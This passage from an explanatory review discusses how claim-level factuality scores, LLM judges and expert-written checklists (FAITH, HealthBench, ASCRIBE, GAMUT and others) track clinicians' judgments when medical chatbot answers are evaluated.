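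The evidence still comes from 100 patients at one hospital, most of it from intensive care notes written between 2001 and 2012. Those records lack the outpatient visits and ward notes that make a modern chart so long. The median patient in VeriFact-BHC had 25 notes, compared with 400 in Cahoon and colleagues' Stanford sample. Finding the right 50 facts among 400 notes, many of them copies, is much harder than the searches VeriFact has been shown to handle.

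## How well the scores track accuracy where errors are costly

A claim-by-claim score helps a hospital choose a chatbot only if it predicts how often the chatbot's answers are wrong and how much harm the wrong ones could do. To test whether it does, researchers need experts to judge the scored answers for truth, safety or likely harm. No clinician judged the claims in the MedScore study this way. The clinicians who tested VeriFact judged only whether the patient's record supported each claim.

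### FAITH and clinicians' ratings

Zhou and colleagues compared FAITH, their knowledge-graph checker, with ratings from 20 British clinicians who each had at least five years' experience. Each clinician rated five answers to questions from a set of 16, scoring factuality, relevance, potential harm and overall quality from 1 to 5. Some answers came from GPT-4o, some from Llama 3.1, and the rest were the official answers. Each answer had at least two raters, and agreement between raters was fairly good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64.

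FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the clinicians' ratings, which means they account for about half of the variation in those ratings. This was the highest correlation of any method tested, including FActScore. BLEU, which counts shared words, reached only 0.08. The test covered at most 48 answers, three for each of 16 questions, so the true correlation for FAITH could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.8.

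Part of the correlation may reflect differences between the three sources of answers. The clinicians rated the official answers highest, GPT-4o's next and Llama's lowest. Any measure that ranked the sources in this order would correlate with the ratings, even if it did not distinguish good GPT-4o answers from bad ones.

FAITH was less accurate on individual claims. When clinicians gave an answer less than the top score for factuality, they also marked its most incorrect claim. FAITH found these claims with an F1 of 0.62. The marked claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims in 83.6% of cases, but that is a modest result if a typical answer contained only eight or ten claims.

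In another test, Zhou and colleagues used examination questions with known answers. When they had GPT-4o withhold the answers with the lowest FAITH scores, the accuracy of the remaining answers rose more than when it withheld answers based on its own uncertainty. A FAITH score is therefore some indication of whether an answer is correct, even where it misjudges particular claims.

### Agreement depends on the criterion

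Much of the other evidence concerns *judges*, language models that grade an answer against a written criterion such as safety or completeness. Judges usually read the whole answer instead of separate claims, but comparing their grades with clinicians' grades shows which questions a model tends to answer as an expert would.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies of LLM judges. Simple agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% across the 13 studies they compared on this measure, with a median of 83%. The result can vary greatly with the expert standard used. In one study, the judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51%. Only five of the 54 studies on clinical decisions were mainly about clinical safety and quality.

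Several studies report agreement separately for each criterion. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) graded AI systems that deal directly with patients. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) graded replies to users showing signs of psychosis. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) graded second opinions on difficult published cases, and *MedCaseAgent* (2026) graded case reports on rare diseases.

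| What the judge graded | Measure | Best agreement | Worst agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with patients | Ratings within one point | Conversational quality, 93% | Clinical safety, 79% |
| Replies to users with psychosis | Cohen's kappa | "No Referral", 0.97 | "Embellishes", 0.34 |
| Second opinions | Average gap on a scale of 0 to 3 | Management, 0.50 | Final conclusion, 1.67 |
| Case reports | Pairs of ratings that agreed | Omission, 26 of 30 | Factuality, 23 of 30 |

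The first two rows suggest that judges agree with people on whether an answer contains something, such as a referral, but agree less on how the answer might affect a patient. The third row fits this pattern only partly, because the judge had an average gap of 1.07 points on safety but did well on management, which also takes clinical judgment. The sample in the last row is too small to rank the criteria, since a difference of three pairs could easily be chance.

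Bokov and colleagues report an average gap of 1.67 points between the judge's and the physician's scores for the final conclusion. A judge that gave every answer a middling 1.5 would do better, because it could never be more than 1.5 points away from the physician. The published gaps apparently include a penalty for missing scores, which may explain some of the poor result. They also seem to rest on very little data. The researchers set aside 30 cases for the check, but the averages and their spread over three runs are exactly what six or nine ratings per criterion would produce.

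Clinicians disagree with each other about the same criteria, so low agreement with them doesn't always mean the judge is wrong. In *PatientAgentBench*, the judge and a clinician scored clinical helpfulness within one point of each other 80% of the time, compared with 63% for two clinicians. When the judge differed from the clinicians, it tended to be stricter.

Other judges have been too lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested whether models responded appropriately to incomplete information. The stricter of two independent clinicians accepted 52% of a sample of 50 answers. All four judges accepted 14 to 32 percentage points more, and adding judges did not make the combined verdict more valid.

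A judge can also miss a whole category. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether models gave in to patients in simulated emergency consultations. A panel of three judges agreed almost perfectly with two physicians about when a model had given in (kappas of 0.94 and 0.96). But one physician classed five of the 95 conversations as avoidance and the other classed ten, while the panel never used that label.

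The most favourable result comes from *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), where a judge and human annotators agreed on 95.4% of 3,864 items and on more than 91% in every category, including safety. Each session had about 18 items, so each item was probably a narrow question. The paper describes the annotators only as "trained", and their opinions may differ from practising doctors'.

A judge that is reliable on one criterion can be unreliable on another, so Bokov and colleagues recommend validating a judge on each criterion separately. They cite a 2026 study by Williams and others in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria. In claim-by-claim scoring, then, a model's good agreement on whether a passage supports a claim is not evidence that it can identify which errors are dangerous.

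### Experts checking claims from Reddit

Comparing a verifier with experts assumes that the experts can agree on a verdict. *Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025; final version published at ACL in July 2026) tested this assumption by giving clinical experts the verifier's job.

The claims came from RedHOT, a collection of 22,000 Reddit posts about 24 health conditions. Each claim states or implies that a treatment or exposure affects an outcome. For each claim, the experts received the full post, a note of the population, intervention and outcome involved, and ten abstracts of randomised controlled trials, which assign treatments by chance. A dense search had retrieved the abstracts from a large database.

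Five experts marked how relevant each abstract's patients, treatment and outcome were. If a trial was relevant overall, they also recorded how far it supported or refuted the claim. They then weighed all ten abstracts together, chose one of six verdicts and wrote a paragraph explaining it. The verdicts ranged from "Refutes" to "Supports", with "No Relevant Abstracts" as a separate option. The experts could add a second verdict based on their own clinical knowledge.

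Each expert checked 20 claims over three rounds, which produced 1,000 judgments of abstracts and 100 explained verdicts. The experts spent four hours in meetings discussing disagreements and improving the instructions. In the last round, all five checked the same five claims.

| Judgment in the last round | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Is the trial's treatment relevant? | 0.71 |
| Are its patients relevant? | 0.42 |
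| Is its outcome relevant? | 0.20 |
| Is the abstract relevant overall? | 0.16 |
| Does the trial support the claim? | 0.17 |
| Do the ten abstracts together support the claim? | 0.12 |
| Does clinical knowledge support the claim? | −0.18 |

A kappa of 0.12 is barely better than chance, but the experts were less divided than it suggests. Of the 25 verdicts based on the abstracts, 20 were "No Relevant Abstracts", and all the experts chose it for three of the five claims, so at least 68% of the pairs of verdicts on the same claim matched. Kappa is low because random labelling in the same proportions would match at least 64% of the time. The experts mostly agreed that the trials could not settle a claim, and they split over the two claims where some of them saw relevant evidence.

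Joseph and colleagues identify three obstacles behind these results.

Some claims can't be linked to a trial. For example, one person with epilepsy asked whether grapefruit interferes with the drugs oxcarbazepine and levetiracetam, which no trial has tested. Other claims don't name a treatment, or would need a trial that is unethical (such as one that assigned people to smoke), impractical or of little use to medicine. The researchers had run an automatic filter to remove claims that trials could not test, but many got through.

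A FActScore-style verifier would label all such claims "not supported", whether or not they were true. This obstacle looks larger in the study because the experts could use only trials. A pharmacology reference might answer the question about grapefruit, and the researchers suggest adding observational studies and case reports.

Experts can interpret an underspecified claim in different ways. A person taking medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) felt that it stopped working for the last ten days of each menstrual cycle, and wrote that herbs are proven to help with "regulating the cycle". Some of the experts took "regulating" to mean easing menstrual symptoms, and others took it to mean skipping a period. They also thought the person was wrong about the cycle affecting the medication, but disagreed about whether that should change the verdict.

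This is a problem for methods that rewrite claims so that they stand alone, such as Gunjal and Durrett's molecular facts. An evaluator could choose one meaning of "regulating", find a trial that supports it and mark the claim as supported. The verdict would then seem to support the person's explanation of why the medication stopped working, without addressing what the person wanted to know.

**Subjective verdicts.** Another post suggested that pineapple juice helps with sinus problems. If the writer meant within a few days, the claim would be false. One expert might call this a minor inaccuracy because the juice may help slowly and less than proper treatment. Another might call it a serious falsehood because someone could rely on a quick fix that doesn't work. The experts often wrote similar explanations even when their labels differed, and they often accepted each other's reasoning in discussion.

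The researchers conclude that a medical fact-checker should hold a conversation with the user instead of returning a single verdict. It would ask what the person meant, steer an untestable question towards a related one that has evidence, present more than one expert view, and decline to give a verdict if there is no evidence. An evaluator scoring thousands of stored answers cannot hold this conversation because it has no user to question.

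The study is small, and the researchers warn against generalising from its agreement figures. The second obstacle is probably less severe for chatbot answers, because chatbots tend to write more explicitly than people on Reddit. The third applies just as much to chatbots. Experts who agree on the evidence can still disagree about how bad an error is, and weighting errors by severity requires settling how bad each one is.

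### Ranking systems without settling each claim

A developer choosing between two models may need only a correct ranking, which a metric can produce even if many of its verdicts are wrong. There is some evidence that FAITH ranks models correctly. Zhou and colleagues applied it to FactPICO, a set of 345 summaries of medical trials with experts' factuality ratings, and it ranked the three models that had written the summaries in the same order as the experts did. But a random ranking of three models would match the experts' ranking one time in six. The correlation of 0.61 between FAITH's scores and the experts' ratings is better evidence.

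*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports that a jury of language models agreed closely with expert panels' rankings. The jury also came closer to the original panels' scores than a second group of human experts did, although that group rescored only 30 cases.

These results support using automatic scores to compare systems, although Fiedler's biology test showed that graders can rank systems in the wrong order. Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the chatbot that came first out of eight is safe enough to use, or whether a particular answer it gives a patient is accurate.

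### What precision leaves out

Precision counts errors without regard to their consequences. The answers in this table each began with 20 claims.

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One dangerous dose, everything else correct | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| Two harmless errors in dates, everything else correct | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| The first answer after someone deletes a correct warning | 18 of 19 | 94.7% |

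The answer that could kill someone scores higher than the one with two wrong dates. Deleting the warning from the first answer makes it even more dangerous but lowers its score by only 0.3 points.

Weighting the claims can fix the first problem. If the claim about the dose counted ten times as much as an ordinary claim, the first answer would score 19/29, or 66%, well below the second. But the disagreement over pineapple juice suggests that experts would often choose different weights.

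Bokov and colleagues cap scores instead. Under their rules, a single invented, clinically important fact, such as a test result that isn't in the source, reduces the factual accuracy score to zero. If the diagnosis or treatment plan relies on that fact, the scores for those parts cannot exceed 1 out of 3. Good writing elsewhere in the answer cannot make up for the error. The rule is simpler than a full set of weights, but experts still have to agree on which facts are clinically important.

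Neither approach detects the missing warning. That takes recall, and therefore a list of what the answer should contain.

### Lists of what an answer should contain

For K-QA, a 2024 dataset of real questions from patients, physicians wrote answers to a sample of the questions, split them into short statements and marked the ones that a good answer must include. One score is the share of these must-have statements that a chatbot's answer covers, and another counts the statements that it contradicts. Omitting a must-have warning lowers the first score, and giving a wrong dose raises the second if the physicians' answer gave the right one. The drawback is that physicians have to write and split an answer for every new question.

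OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, did this on a much larger scale. Its 262 physicians wrote 48,562 grading criteria for 5,000 conversations. The criteria are worth different numbers of points, and harmful content can lose points, so both omissions and dangerous statements affect the score. A language model grades the responses. Few organisations could recruit that many physicians, and someone would have to revise the criteria whenever medical advice changed.

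Clinical notes offer a cheaper source for the list, because the conversation or record behind a note already contains the facts. DocLens, a 2024 method by Xie and others, uses them to measure claim recall as well as precision. Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (2026), in *ASCRIBE*, adapted this to notes on consultations in Thailand and sorted the facts by clinical significance. They worked out six levels with physicians:

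| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Affects the diagnosis | Symptoms, examination findings, test results |
| Affects the treatment | Medicines, procedures, follow-up plans |
| Required in every record | Drug allergies, other illnesses, smoking |
| Useful at follow-up | Advice given, referrals, treatment goals |
| For future reference | Unrelated family or social history |
| Irrelevant | Repetition, administrative details |

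Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, extracted the facts from each conversation and assigned the levels, so physicians did not have to list the facts for every patient. One recall score covers all the facts, and another covers only those in the top three levels. The table gives results for 44 real consultations at one clinic. Gemma 4 E4B is a small open model from Google.

| Model | Statements supported | Facts included, all levels | Facts included, top three levels |
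|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 92.5% | 55.7% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.4, told to list and rank the facts first | 98.3% | 62.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma, no extra training | 87.7% | 42.5% | 48.0% |
| Gemma, trained to match reference notes word for word | 87.9% | 35.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma, trained on precision, recall and significance | 89.6% | 69.7% | 77.9% |

The three versions of Gemma score within two points of each other on precision, but their recall of the important facts ranges from 40% to 78%. GPT-5.4 with an ordinary prompt beats the last version of Gemma on precision, but its recall of the important facts is almost 14 points lower. Some of Gemma's lead may come from training on the same scores that the researchers then used to test it.

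A note should leave out much of what people say in a consultation, so recall of 55.7% over all levels isn't bad in itself. The 64.3% for the top three levels is more worrying, though it is probably an underestimate. Kalavantavanich and colleagues compared their recall judge with one physician on 571 facts and found a kappa of 0.76. The judge rarely credited a fact that was absent, but it missed about 18% of the facts that the physician found in the notes. If the same error rates hold for the 44 consultations, correcting for them would raise the 64.3% to about 77%, and GPT-5.4's notes would still lack nearly a quarter of the important facts.

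The second recall score excludes some levels of statement and counts the rest equally, so omitting a drug allergy lowers it as much as omitting a minor symptom. Advice to the patient belongs to the fourth level, which is excluded, so a note could omit the doctor's warning to come back if the pain got worse without lowering this score. The precision score does not use the levels, so an invented dose counts the same as any other unsupported statement. The validation is also thin, because only one physician checked the two judges. The precision judge's kappa was 0.70 on 240 statements.

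GAMUT, the benchmark that subtracts points for contradictions, deals with severity more directly. Suppose a question has five essential items, and an answer meets four of them and everything on the two lower levels. The answer scores 0.88 if it omits the fifth item and 0.60 if it contradicts it. A dangerous dose would therefore lower the score substantially, as long as the right dose was on the list. If the list doesn't cover doses, a wrong one doesn't lower the score, so a checklist of this kind needs a precision score beside it.

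An item in GAMUT's lists can also require "at least two" of several acceptable options, or steps in the right order. Chen and colleagues report that 98% of the 1,813 questions needed at least one item that was more than an isolated fact.

The results again show more omissions than errors. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed 29.2% of the items and contradicted 4.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of contradictions, at 2.6%, but missed 38.6% of the items, which a precision score would barely reflect.

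Chen and colleagues tried to save human effort by having a language model research each question and draft the list. Ordinary annotators could not improve on the drafts, so a small trained team revised them over two rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, acting as judges, ranked all 14 tested models in the same order, and their scores for each model differed by less than two points. This agreement shows that the scores are repeatable, but not that they match expert opinion, since both judges were language models. The questions are about everyday things such as food, plants and cars, and no clinician has checked whether the penalty for a contradiction reflects medical harm.

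K-QA and HealthBench need physicians for every question, while ASCRIBE needs them mainly to define the levels and check the judges. ASCRIBE saves physicians' time by relying on a language model to decide which facts matter, but the studies of judges suggest that models and clinicians agree least reliably on this kind of decision.

### Law and finance

Zhou and colleagues suggest that FAITH could be adapted to law and finance, but they tested it only on medical text, so its correlation with clinicians does not show how lawyers or accountants would rate such a system. Legal claims often depend on the country and the date, and a small exception can reverse the answer, so the method would have the same problems with lost conditions and outdated sources as in medicine. Anyone using it in either field would need a knowledge graph of the relevant rules and a new comparison with experts.
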